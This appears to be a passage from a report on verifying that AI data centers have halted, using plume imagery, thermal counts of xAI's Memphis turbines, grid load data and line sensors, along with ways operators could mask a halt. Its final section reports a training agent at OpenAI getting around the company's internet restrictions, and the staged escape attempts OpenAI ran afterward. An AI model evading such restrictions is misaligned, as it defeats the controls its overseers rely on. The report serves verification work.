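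Climate TRACE, a coalition that tracks greenhouse gas emissions, has analyzed plumes on a much larger scale. In *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024), researchers from two of its members, WattTime and TransitionZero, trained models to estimate a power station's output from Landsat 8, Sentinel-2 and PlanetScope satellite images.

The researchers used 74 power stations with natural-draft towers and 99 with wet scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the exhaust and leave it full of moisture. All were in the United States, Europe or Australia, had at least 500 MW of capacity and ran mostly on coal. They matched each image to the output the plant reported for that time, and counted a plant as "on" if it was generating more than 5% of its capacity.

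For the scrubber models, they discarded images taken in weather that would hide a plume:

- at 14 °C or more with humidity of 26% or less
- at 24 °C or more with humidity of 36% or less
- at 32 °C or more, whatever the humidity

The score for the on/off models is mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for one that always predicts "on". The table gives the scores for natural-draft towers, first on held-out stations from the training group and then on stations that didn't meet the strict selection rules.

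| Satellite images | Held-out stations | Other stations |
|---|---|---|
| PlanetScope and Sentinel-2 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.74–0.78 |
| Landsat 8 | 0.81–0.90 (includes scrubbers) | about 0.72 |

The drop matters because a data center would differ more from the training group than any of these power stations did. Estimates of output were rougher. For natural-draft towers, the typical error from one PlanetScope or Sentinel-2 image was 20–22 percentage points of capacity. Combining images to estimate a 30-day average reduced the error to 15–20 points in most tests.

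Many of the errors make a working plant look less active than it is. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* warns of this in hot, dry regions and at plants that switch off their scrubbers. At three Turkish plants with scrubbers, the models underestimated output by an average of 30 to 41 percentage points of capacity. The satellites also pass in the morning, so the estimates are wrong for plants that run mainly at other times.

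The researchers discarded images with a plume if the plant had reported no generation for at least an hour, because they considered the data faulty. That is a sensible way to clean training data, but it limits how far the scores apply to a halt. Someone checking a halt would be looking for exactly these cases, where a plume is visible at a site reported to be off.

An outside check found that the method works well on average but poorly for individual plants. *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) compared Climate Trace's 2019 estimates for 65 American power stations with a database built mainly from smokestack monitors and fuel records. The mean difference was −1.1%, but the standard deviation was 46.4%, and only 28 of the 65 estimates were within 20% of the database's figure. High and low errors cancel out in a national total,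 but not in an estimate for a single site.

For power stations whose activity satellites can't measure, Climate TRACE assumes the average level of use for that fuel and country, according to *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025). This estimate wouldn't change if the plant stopped. Assuming average use at a data center with dry coolers would have the same flaw.

### What carries over to a data center

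A reactor's heat is strong evidence that it is making plutonium, because fission produces both. After a shutdown, the remaining heat falls below 1% of full power within about a day. But an idling data center still gives off enough heat for its cooling towers to keep making plumes in cold weather.

Satellites also have more time to detect nuclear production than a short AI training run. Zhang and von Hippel note that making a practical concentration of plutonium takes at least several weeks, and that a diffusion plant needs two or three months to reach steady production of weapon-grade uranium. A satellite that returns every few days is frequent enough for both, but it could easily miss a banned training run that takes only a few hours.

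A nuclear site can stop making one product and stay hot because it still makes another, so heat alone may not reveal the halt. Portsmouth stopped making highly enriched uranium in 1993, but its roofs were still hot in March 1994 because it was enriching uranium for power stations. At Ozersk in Russia, all five plutonium-production reactors had reportedly closed by the end of 1990. Part of the nearby lake was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest in a 1987 image and up to 15 °C warmer in 1993, presumably because of reactors that made tritium.

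A data center can make the same kind of switch more easily, and its plumes wouldn't reveal the change. Beyond Parallel similarly warns that thermal images can't show whether a reactor is undergoing maintenance or producing plutonium for weapons.

At a data center with wet cooling towers, plumes are most useful for testing a claim that everything is off. On a cold, damp morning when other towers nearby have plumes, a plume at the site would contradict the claim. The absence of a plume would be fairly good evidence that the towers were releasing little heat at that moment, provided the operator hadn't modified them or switched to dry cooling.

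Water use could provide a steadier signal. If evaporation carries away three quarters of the heat, a site drawing 100 MW loses about 110 tonnes of water an hour, and one idling at 35 MW loses about 40. A utility's water meter would record that difference in hot or cold weather, unless the site also had its own well.

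## On-site gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data centers

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set up its own power plant beside its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, so the public grid's load data showed only part of the electricity the site used. (SpaceX now owns xAI, which goes by the name SpaceXAI.) In April 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that fewer than half of the plant's gas turbines were running. Later that month, an environmental group checked the mayor's statement with a thermal camera, in a rare public test of a claim that machines at an AI site were off.

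### Fifteen turbines or 33

Colossus 1 occupies a former oven factory. The factory's substation could supply only 8 MW right away, while xAI's first 100,000 chips needed 150 MW (Wittenberg 2025, *‘How come I can’t breathe?’*). xAI made up the difference with gas turbines.

The public had trouble finding out how many turbines there were. Local officials first suggested 18, and xAI's permit application in January 2025 listed 15. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal advocacy group that opposes them, then obtained aerial photographs showing 35. Mayor Paul Young replied that only 15 were running and the rest were for backup.

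Ordinary photographs couldn't settle that, so SELC arranged a second flight, which its *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* lists under April 24, 2025. According to Gillies in *Inside the reporting*, a photographer used a handheld thermal camera from an airplane. Wittenberg reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat.

Neither Young nor Musk responded to Wittenberg's requests for comment. xAI's environmental consultant, Shannon Lynn, argued in a webinar that temporary turbines needed no permits if they stayed no more than 364 days.

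The mayor's claim was unusually easy to test because it gave a number of turbines, and a camera could count them individually. If 15 turbines were running and 20 were backups, at least 18 of the backups must have looked hot by mistake. Even if the camera misread a third of idle turbines, the chance of 18 or more errors among 20 would be about one in four million. That calculation assumes independent errors, and a shared cause such as sunlight could warm all the casings at once, but sunlight can't heat a turbine stack nearly as much as exhaust does.

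Turbine exhaust is typically several hundred degrees. By the T⁴ rule, a surface at 500 °C radiates about 44 times as much heat as one at 27 °C, so a running turbine stands out far more clearly than a data center's chillers. The same count might be possible from thermal satellite images. If a hot stack filled a third of one of SatVu's 3.5 m pixels, that pixel would be about 15 times as bright as its surroundings.

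Up to two weeks passed between the mayor's claim and SELC's flight, so xAI could have started more turbines in between. A turbine can also be hot because it stopped recently or is spinning without supplying power, though neither seems likely for 18 turbines at once. SELC had a stake in the outcome, and the news reports of 33 hot turbines are all based on its flight.

In November 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote that it understood the turbines would stop within a few months, but this also turned out to be wrong. The EPA had suggested that the county monitor the air to confirm the turbines' emissions, and Wittenberg found that this monitoring had not happened by May 2025.

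### Across the state line

xAI used the same approach for its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. This time it put the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data center. SELC's *xAI built an illegal power plant to power its data center* (2026) counts 27 of them, with a combined capacity of up to 495 MW. None had an air permit.

In late January 2026 the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone beside the site. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were running, while public records showed that 18 had run at some point since November. The figures are compatible because the images covered one moment and the records covered about three months. Three experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, reviewed the images, and Gillies describes the count of 15 as a minimum.

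Floodlight's work is better documented than SELC's, but it was a different kind of test because Mississippi's regulator agreed that turbines were operating and disputed only whether they needed permits. The drone flight was also hard to arrange. A storm delayed it by several days, airspace limits ruled out a nearby park, and the reporter took off from a backyard across the street with the permission of the resident.

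The plant kept growing, as the table shows.

| Date | Site | Turbines present | Turbines running |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, mayor's claim | Colossus 1 | 35 | 15 |
| April 2025, SELC's thermal images | Colossus 1 | 35 | 33 |
| January 2026, Floodlight's thermal images | Southaven | 27 | at least 15 |
| July 2026, news report | Southaven | 59 | not given |
| October 2026, news report on the lawsuit | Southaven | 69 | not given |

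The July figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) and the October figure from Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026 to stop it from running the turbines without permits. On October 30 the judge refused to dismiss the case and rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were exempt as mobile equipment. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) notes that she had not yet decided whether to order a shutdown while the case continues. If she orders one, someone will need a way to check that the turbines are off.

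### Eleven turbines "powered down"

xAI has since made a shutdown claim of its own. In July 2026 the company said that removing all the unpermitted turbines would take a year, according to Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*. A month later it announced that 11 turbines at Southaven had been "successfully powered down", as Bennett (2026), in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*, reports.

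xAI's claim is harder to test than the mayor's. The mayor had said how many turbines were running, so any hot turbines beyond that number contradicted him. A thermal image of 11 cold turbines at Southaven would be consistent with xAI's announcement, but also with an ordinary day, since as many as 12 of the 27 turbines were cold when Floodlight flew over in January. To check the claim, an observer would need to know which 11 turbines xAI meant and photograph them repeatedly.

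Removal is easier to confirm, because an ordinary photograph can show that a turbine is gone. But these turbines sit on trailers, so xAI can use them elsewhere. When the company began removing turbines from Colossus 1 in May 2025, SELC's *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) raised the concern that they would move to the second data center.

The schedule can also slip. Mississippi normally lets the trailer-mounted turbines run for up to 12 months, but it gave some of them five more months because their permanent replacements were late, according to Mississippi Today.

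### What replaces the missing grid data

A utility that supplies only part of a site's electricity can easily misread a change in load. xAI's turbines could take over when the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's power supplier, asked large customers to cut demand. The site's draw from the grid would then drop sharply while every chip kept running.

Generating power on site hides a data center's electricity use from the utility but makes the site easier to detect with a thermal camera. If a gas turbine turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, supplying 100 MW to the example site takes 300 MW of gas, and the other 200 MW becomes heat at the turbines. The site as a whole then gives off about three times as much heat as it would on grid power, and much of it leaves through a few very hot stacks.

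The number of hot turbines is only a rough guide to the load. With 16 MW turbines, the example site would need seven during typical AI work and three when idling at 35 MW. But an operator could keep all seven running at 5 MW each. This would waste fuel, but a thermal image might show no drop.

A gas meter would be much more informative. At full efficiency, the turbines would burn roughly 30,000 cubic meters of gas an hour during typical AI work and about 10,500 when the data center was idling. The real idle figure would be somewhat higher, since turbines are less efficient at low power, but the drop would still be obvious. A pipeline company's records could therefore largely replace an electricity meter, provided the site had no stored fuel and the pipeline served no other customers. For diesel generators, observers could count tanker deliveries, although a full tank would let the site run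 for some time without any.

Air pollution is a less reliable signal. Wittenberg reports that one turbine model at Colossus 1 emits nitrogen oxides, which form smog, at 9 parts per million in its exhaust. Planned pollution controls would cut that to 2 parts per million, a 78% reduction, without reducing the power supply. Someone watching only the pollution might then wrongly conclude that most of the turbines had stopped.

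SELC cites a study based on NASA data that found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived. A 3% fall after a shutdown would be very hard to attribute to one data center, because South Memphis also has an oil refinery, a steel mill and a large gas-fired power station. The annual tonnages in the lawsuit are estimates of what the turbines could emit, so they would stay the same if the turbines stopped.

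Carbon dioxide emissions track fuel use more closely than nitrogen oxide emissions do, and pollution controls for nitrogen oxides barely change how much carbon dioxide the turbines emit. Continuous carbon dioxide readings from sensors in the stacks would be good evidence of how much gas the turbines were burning, but the operator would normally control those sensors.

State permits for Southaven revealed eight converted jet engines of up to 50 MW each, or up to 400 MW in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. Permits show what an operator may install, but not whether the engines are running.

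A missing permit is poor evidence that a site has no turbines. In August 2024, after residents reported seeing turbines, SELC asked the county for xAI's permits, and the county had none on file. Officials treated the turbines as temporary, so xAI could run them without producing the records that outsiders would normally check.

Neighbors can also hear the turbines, even at night and under cloud. According to Scientific American, low-frequency noise from the Southaven plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb. Noise complaints in November 2025 were the first public sign that the unpermitted turbines there were running. A microphone outside the fence could record for months at little cost, though the recordings might not show whether ten or 15 turbines were running, or whether those turbines had permits.

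### When the turbines stop

A cold turbine is good evidence that it is not generating electricity. Whether the computers have stopped too depends on their other sources of power, which changed over time at Colossus 1. When the site had only 8 MW from the grid, stopping every turbine would have forced nearly all the chips to shut down. The Tennessee Valley Authority later approved 150 MW of grid power, enough to run the original 100,000 chips without any turbines.

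xAI in fact planned to remove turbines as new substations came into service. After SELC threatened to sue in June 2025, the company removed all the unpermitted ones, and the county permitted 15 others. An observer who took the removals as a sign of a halt would have been wrong. Floodlight photographed some of the permitted turbines running at Colossus 1 the following January.

Batteries could cover a shorter gap. Jacobs reports that Epoch AI saw completed battery facilities for Colossus 2. The banned three-hour training run on 100,000 H100s would draw about 120 MW, so a 360 MWh battery could power it with every turbine off. One 16 MW turbine would then need about a day to recharge the battery, leaving observers a longer but much fainter signal.

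An observer using idle turbines as evidence that AI workloads had stopped would also need readings from the grid connection and the batteries for the same period. If none of the three sources was supplying power, and the site had no hidden generators, the computers would have to be off.

The opposite inference is weak as well. A hot turbine may be supplying an AI model, idle servers or a battery.

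### How far on-site power has spread

xAI was early, but other AI companies are now buying their own power plants. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reportedly took over commitments for 1.7 GW of gas generators in September 2026, according to Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* (2026). That is equivalent to about 9% of the facility power of all 96 data centers in Epoch AI's catalogue, if facility power is 1.3 times IT power. The generators are on order, so this is a measure of plans and not of current use.

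Floodlight cites an estimate by Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, that natural gas accounts for about 75% of the power that data centers are building for themselves. The high share of gas helps observers because gas plants, unlike solar panels and batteries, emit hot exhaust that can be photographed.

SpaceX has also applied to build 35 gas turbines with a capacity of 748 MW for a computing complex at Starbase, Texas. TechRadar's *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center* (2026) adds that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to make data centers disclose their electricity and water use. If the rule covered the electricity that sites generate as well as what they buy, it would provide much of the information that is missing from grid records when data centers run their own power plants.

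## Grid and substation data: the sudden loss of 1,500 MW in Northern Virginia

On the evening of July 10, 2024, dozens of data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected from the power grid in under two minutes. To the grid operator they seemed to have shut down, but their computers were still running on backup power. The event shows roughly what a mass halt would look like in grid data, and how easily an observer could mistake a switch to backup power for one.

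### Six faults in 82 seconds

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated the event. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the event to a lightning arrester, a device that protects a power line from voltage surges. The arrester failed on a 230 kV line at 7:00 p.m. and caused a short circuit.

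Circuit breakers cut off the line within 42 milliseconds and then automatically reconnected it in case the fault had cleared. It hadn't, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, each time lowering nearby voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

During voltage dips, data centers run on an uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries that takes over instantly and returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. But many of these sites also had controls that counted the dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, moved the load to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load dropped off the grid at that point and stayed off for hours, out of a total loss of about 1,500 MW.

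Power plants were suddenly producing more electricity than customers were using, so the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise voltage.

NERC doesn't say how many data centers were involved. Reuters (2025) counted 60, and *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts the number at about 70, so the average site was drawing 21 to 25 MW. Reuters also identified the line as Dominion Energy's Ox-Possum line near Fairfax.

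### The load left and the computers stayed on

NERC established that no utility equipment had disconnected the load. The data centers' own controls did, and the owners told NERC they had switched to backup power. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes the same process in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. The batteries take over, the generators get a signal to start, and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". If the 60 data centers had really shut down, millions of people would have noticed the outages, because the district carries much of the world's internet traffic.

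An observer with perfect grid data could therefore have recorded a fall of 1,500 MW and wrongly concluded that the machines had stopped. The data also couldn't identify AI work. NERC found that the lost load was all data centers, but it doesn't say how much of it, if any, was AI.

The way a site's load drops and returns can help an engineer work out what kind of backup power it has, but not what its computers are doing. A site with ordinary batteries returns to the grid soon after a voltage dip, while one with a diesel rotary system, in which a flywheel carries the load until an engine starts, usually stays off the grid until someone switches it back.

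A meter on a single site could help distinguish a halt in AI work from a switch to backup power. If the 100 MW example site stops its AI work but leaves the machines idling, it keeps drawing 21 to 44 MW from the grid, and its cooling takes about ten minutes to settle. If it moves everything to backup, its grid draw immediately falls to nearly zero. Such a drop is therefore a reason to look for running generators.

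An operator who knew this could imitate the pattern of a halt. NERC says centralized battery units typically handle 2 to 5 MW each, so moving 13 to 33 of them to generators, one after another, would lower the site's grid draw from 100 MW to 35 MW at any pace the operator chose. Sustaining the imitation would be harder, because generating 100 MW takes roughly a tanker of diesel an hour and produces hot exhaust.

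### A larger repeat in July 2026

The same thing has happened at least twice more in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states from New Jersey to Kentucky. On July 22, 2026, a conductor pulled loose from a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) calls the result the largest load transfer PJM has experienced.

| Date | Load lost | Data centers involved | Peak frequency | Time off the grid |
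|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2024 | about 1,500 MW | 60 or about 70 | 60.047 Hz | hours, for most of the load |
| February 17, 2025 | about 1,500 MW | about 40 | not given | not given |
| July 22, 2026 | about 3,800 MW | not given | 60.092 Hz | up to 30 minutes |

The 2026 records show how detailed a grid operator's data is. Between 7:55:45 and 7:56:45 a.m., PJM went from a power shortage of 246 MW to a surplus of 3,928 MW. Its exports to neighboring grids rose from about 2,100 MW to 5,300 MW in half a minute. In Dominion's zone, which covers most of Virginia, load fell 22% between one minute and the next, from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW.

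Even so, the records don't agree exactly. The zone's load fell by 3,869 MW, but Dominion's preliminary timeline lists two losses, of 2,970 and 1,099 MW, totaling 4,069 MW. PJM's total load fell by 3,779 MW. On PJM's chart, the load reached its lowest point at 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second loss. The largest and smallest figures differ by 290 MW, nearly three times the full draw of the example site, so regional measurements are a poor way to check on one building, even when the people reading them have no reason to mislead.

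These false stops may become more common. Savalia cites NERC's count of two sudden data center load reductions above 1 GW in 2025 and many more above 0.1 GW. A drop as large as the example site's entire draw is therefore fairly ordinary, and on its own is weak evidence of a halt.

Grid operators will order some future drops in load. On July 2, 2026, PJM warned large customers that they might have to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes, although ReliabilityFirst, which monitors grid reliability in the region, reports that PJM never gave the order. According to Spotlight PA (2026), PJM has proposed a registry of large electricity users, some of which it could force to switch to backup power or cut their use in an emergency. An observer would need to know about every such order before drawing conclusions from a fall in load.

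### Who can see the load of one site

Several parties measure the electricity going to a data center, and they see very different amounts of detail.

| Source | Coverage | Time resolution | Who has access | Could a foreign rival get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's meter at the site | One site's supply from the grid | Usually 15 minutes to an hour for billing, finer with live monitoring | The utility and the customer | Only with consent or through espionage |
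| Grid operator's substation data | Lines, transformers and voltages | Seconds | The utility and the grid operator | Only with consent or through espionage, apart from published summaries |
| Published prices | Individual points on the grid | Five minutes | Anyone | Yes |
| Published load | A zone or a whole region | Five minutes to an hour | Anyone | Yes, if the host country publishes it |
| Commercial line sensors | Selected lines and facilities | About a minute | Paying customers | Possibly, directly or through a front company |
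| Frequency and voltage sensors | The whole grid for frequency, a neighborhood for voltage | Seconds or better | The owner of the sensors | Yes, from a wall socket on the same grid |

The site meter is by far the best of these for confirming that a known site has stopped, because its readings include no other customers' load, but outsiders are least likely to see it. PJM (2026) publishes monthly peaks of data center load for many of its zones. To protect customer privacy, it withholds the past figures for the Baltimore zone, which would be especially useful to an observer because they come from a single large customer.

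Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could get grid data through espionage or install its own measuring devices. They think that if it knew accurately how much energy reached a data center, it could make a reasonable estimate of the computation done there. In Northern Virginia, this method would have given an estimate of almost no computation at sites that were working normally. Wasil and colleagues list masking energy use and building a data center inside a power plant as ways to evade the method. The Virginia sites masked their energy use unintentionally, with equipment that nearly every data center already has.

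Prices can reveal more about one place than published load does, because PJM calculates a separate price for each point on its grid. Part of that price reflects congestion, which occurs when the lines into an area are too full to bring in more cheap power. Grid Status' *Byte Blackouts* examined prices, which anyone in the world could have downloaded, for the Beaumeade substation next to a data center. The congestion price there was about $159 per megawatt-hour just before the 2024 event, then fell by about 97%.

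But the congestion price doesn't measure load. On a mild night with spare capacity on the lines, it might be zero before and after a halt. It can also collapse because a nearby power plant starts up.

Commercial sensors come closer to measuring a single site. Yes Energy's *Live Power* offers electricity traders a live view of crypto mines and data centers, including the largest ones. The company monitors more than 2,000 transmission lines and 800 facilities, using equipment it describes as a small box, a pole and a solar panel. It chooses facilities at its customers' request, so a customer might be able to get a particular data center monitored just by requesting it.

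Such a sensor doesn't have to touch the line. Infocast's *Genscape (Transmission)* describes one that works by detecting the magnetic field around the wires, which is proportional to the current. The current in each wire of a three-phase line is

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage).

At 230 kV, a 100 MW load draws about 250 amperes, and a 35 MW load draws about 88. Twenty meters from the line, the magnetic field at full load might be around one microtesla, or 2% of the Earth's. The line's field reverses 120 times a second, so it is easy to separate from the Earth's steady field with a sensor. When the site goes from typical AI work to idling, the reading falls by about two thirds.

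An observer can use that reading only if they know which lines serve the site. Large data centers usually have more than one supply, and an operator could shift load to a line that nobody is monitoring. If a line also carries power past the site to other customers, the observer needs sensors on both sides of the site and has to subtract one flow from the other.

A foreign government could probably buy data like this in the United States or Britain, where traders already buy it. WatersTechnology's *Genscape Brings Power Supply Monitoring Data to UK Market* describes an American company monitoring 14 power lines on the Scottish border and around London. It's hard to imagine a company doing that beside a Chinese data center during a dispute over whether the site had stopped running AI workloads.

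Sensors far from any transmission line also recorded the 2026 event. Ting Labs, which has 1.4 million power-quality sensors at the customers' end of the wires, recorded the event starting at 7:56:09, the same second that Dominion recorded the line opening. Sensors thousands of miles away detected the change in frequency, while the largest voltage swings were in Virginia and Maryland, which gave a rough location. But Ting Labs took the size of the drop, about 3 GW, from public reports.

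Grid frequency is nearly useless for detecting the shutdown of a single data center. The grid lost about 32 MW of demand for each 0.001 Hz rise in frequency in the 2024 event, and about 41 MW in the 2026 event. At those rates, switching off a 100 MW site would raise the frequency by only 0.002 or 0.003 Hz. Grid Status says NERC aims to keep frequency within 0.036 Hz of 60 Hz, so a change that small would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

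### How large a stop must be to show in public data

Most outsiders can see only a region's published load. The US Energy Information Administration updates its figures every hour with demand for the previous hour, and it says these figures aren't split by type of customer. An analyst looking for a halt in AI workloads can check whether the region's actual load is too far below the forecast.

Dominion's zone had a load of 17,448 MW just before the 2026 event. Smoker and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, put the average error in PJM's hourly forecasts for that month at 1.60%. That figure covers all of PJM. A single zone is probably harder to predict, since errors in different places partly cancel out, so the result below is optimistic. An error of 1.6% in Dominion's zone comes to

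0.016 × 17,448 MW ≈ 280 MW.

If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 280 MW corresponds to a standard deviation of about 350 MW. If a company announces that it will halt its data centers at noon, the analyst might require a shortfall of two standard deviations, or 700 MW, at that time to be reasonably sure it isn't an ordinary forecasting error. Going from typical AI work to idling cuts the example site's demand by only about 65 MW, so 11 such sites would have to stop together.

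Without an announced time, the test has to be stricter. An analyst who checks every hour of the year and requires three standard deviations, or 1,050 MW, would still get about 12 false alarms a year.

The figures for PJM as a whole are even less useful. By the same calculation, a shortfall would have to exceed about 4,000 MW, which is more than the largest load transfer in PJM's history. On the day of that transfer, hot weather made the forecast miss the daily peak by 3.72%, almost as much as the 3.8% of load that the data centers had removed that morning.

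A sudden step is much easier to detect because the analyst can compare the load with its value a few minutes earlier, without using a forecast. Weather and habits change demand gradually. Grid Status reported that demand in Washington, DC, peaked above 5,000 MW on the evenings of July 9 and 10, 2024. Over four hours, it fell by 10% on the first evening and by 16% on the second, when thunderstorms cooled the city. At the faster rate, Dominion's zone would lose about 58 MW every five minutes, so the 1,500 MW drop was about 26 times as large.

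If a 300 MW data center near Washington had wound down over those four hours, nobody could have detected the drop in total demand, because it would have been the same size as the difference in demand between a warm evening and a stormy one.

A decline over weeks is harder still to detect. Forecasters keep updating their models with recent load, so the forecast soon falls to match the lower demand. New customers also replace the lost demand. According to EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026), the summer peak in Dominion's zone was 23,905 MW in 2025, and PJM expects it to grow by an average of 5.4% a year. That is about 108 MW a month, so growth would replace the example site's load in roughly four weeks.

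Hourly figures can hide a very large change in load if it is brief. The 2026 event began about four minutes before 8:00 and ended within half an hour. The average loss from 7:00 to 8:00 was a little over 200 MW, which is less than the typical forecasting error. The average loss over the next hour was at most about 1,700 MW. A site that halted for ten minutes to satisfy an observer, or secretly ran for ten minutes, would barely show up in hourly data.

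A company that wanted to make its shutdown easier to verify could announce the exact minute and shut down all at once. It could also let the observer choose several times for it to switch off and on again. Each repetition would make it less likely that the changes in load were a coincidence, and averaging them would make smaller sites detectable in the five-minute data. The observer would still have to rule out that the site had switched to backup generators.

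A sudden stop large enough to be obvious may be too large for the grid to handle safely. Texas's grid operator has estimated that losing more than about 2,600 MW of demand at once would put its system at risk of failure, according to Blunt and Hiller. If a treaty required every AI data center in a region to halt on the same day, grid operators would want them to do it in stages, perhaps over several hours, which would remove most of the sudden drop that outsiders could see. The operators could still easily track the shutdown in their own readings, so a treaty could require them to share those readings.

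### What a substation reveals from the fence

A large data center usually has its own substation, often outdoors. Someone with a good satellite image can count the transformers and estimate their power rating from their size. This gives the substation's capacity, which doesn't change when the load falls. It also overestimates the maximum load, because utilities normally install a spare transformer. A substation with three 60 MW transformers may serve a load of no more than 120 MW, so that any one can fail without cutting off the customer.

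As at Rockdale, the warmth in SatVu's images is not a reliable sign of a transformer's load. The hum is no more reliable, because most of it comes from the iron core, which hums whenever the transformer has voltage. The cooling fans on a large transformer are more useful because they generally start when it gets hot, although a heat wave can start them too.

The overhead lines also warm and sag under load. As with transformer windings, a line carrying a quarter of its rated current produces only a sixteenth of the heat it would at full rating. Lines to important customers have plenty of spare capacity, so sag is a weak signal.

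Disconnect switches may be the most informative parts of the substation. Their long metal arms swing away from the contacts and leave a visible gap, so that repair crews can see that a circuit is dead. If every line into the site has an open disconnect switch, the site is getting no grid power through that substation. Circuit breakers can also cut the supply, but their contacts are inside sealed tanks, and the small indicator that shows their position can be read only from close by.

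A closed switch is poor evidence that anything is running, since the line may be live but carry almost no current. A satellite would also struggle to show whether a switch is open or closed, because the arm on a 230 kV switch is a few meters long but much thinner than a 30 cm pixel. A person at the fence with a telephoto lens would do better, as would a fixed camera installed with the operator's agreement. For a site that is supposed to be off, an agreement could require the operator to open the disconnect switches and padlock them in view of such a camera. This would cost little and be far more convincing than a low reading in a regional total, but it would not show whether generators behind the building were supplying power.

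### Bitcoin miners in Texas as a test

Researchers could use the mining pauses at Rockdale to test grid data and line sensors as well as thermal images. Many Texas miners buy electricity in advance at a fixed price and sell it back when the market price spikes. Some are also paid for being ready to cut their load. Miners earn a fairly predictable amount per megawatt-hour, so anyone can use public electricity prices to work out when they have a good reason to stop.

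Yes Energy advertises its monitoring partly as a way to detect when mines and data centers cut their power use, because these cuts move the prices its customers trade on. Traders would lose money if they acted on bad readings, so their use of the data is some evidence that the sensors can detect these cuts. A public comparison with the mines' own meters would be much stronger evidence.

Such a comparison wouldn't need many events. If a sensor detected 29 out of 29 stops, an analyst could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. The restarts would provide a second set of trials, and the days with no price spike would show how often the sensor reports a stop that didn't happen. The analyst would have to work without seeing the prices, because they would make the correct answer easy to guess.

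Statewide load data would probably fail this test. In December 2022, a transformer failure in west Texas made nearly 400 mines, data centers, and oil and gas facilities disconnect without warning. Reuters reports that the state lost nearly 1,700 MW, or about 5% of its demand, which implies a total of around 34,000 MW. The Rockdale mine that SatVu photographed uses about 700 MW, or 2% of that total. Losing even the largest mine in the country would barely exceed a typical forecasting error, and would be smaller than that error on a summer afternoon, when demand in Texas can be more than twice as high. Mines also tend to stop together when the price spikes, so a drop in the total wouldn't identify which mines had stopped.

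The 2022 event is a poor test of a halt because it was unplanned and involved both computers and oil pumps. NERC (2026) has since reviewed how crypto mines cut their load when the voltage dips and how they restore it, which should help analysts distinguish these involuntary drops from those that mines are paid to make.

Results from cryptocurrency mines would only partly apply to AI data centers. A mine loses little if its machines stop for an hour, so it has no strong reason to own enough batteries and generators to carry its full load. When its draw from the grid falls, its machines have very probably stopped. The Virginia data centers would have produced the same reading while working normally on backup power. Tests on mines can therefore measure how well a sensor detects a fall in load, but not how often such a fall means that an AI data center has stopped computing.

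Payments for cutting load also create an incentive to cheat. A miner who is paid per megawatt cut could run extra machines beforehand to make the reduction look larger, much as an AI company could run filler work before a halt. The buyer of the reduction can limit this by comparing the mine's load with its meter records from earlier days. Outside observers of an AI data center usually don't have such records.

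## Telling inference from training and other computing with a power meter

In September 2026 OpenAI paused some of its AI work and carried on with the rest, after an agent in one of its training runs got around the company's internet restrictions on September 20. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Tool use means a model can run code or search the web while it works. The announcement didn't mention OpenAI's other models, or inference without tools.

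A pause like that may barely change a data center's load, because the operator can give the freed chips other work. If the 100 MW example site switched every server from training to inference, its draw might even rise, since the inference site that Vercellino and colleagues simulated had a slightly higher peak than their training site. Some of OpenAI's safety work during the pause also needed computing. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments before it restarted training, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

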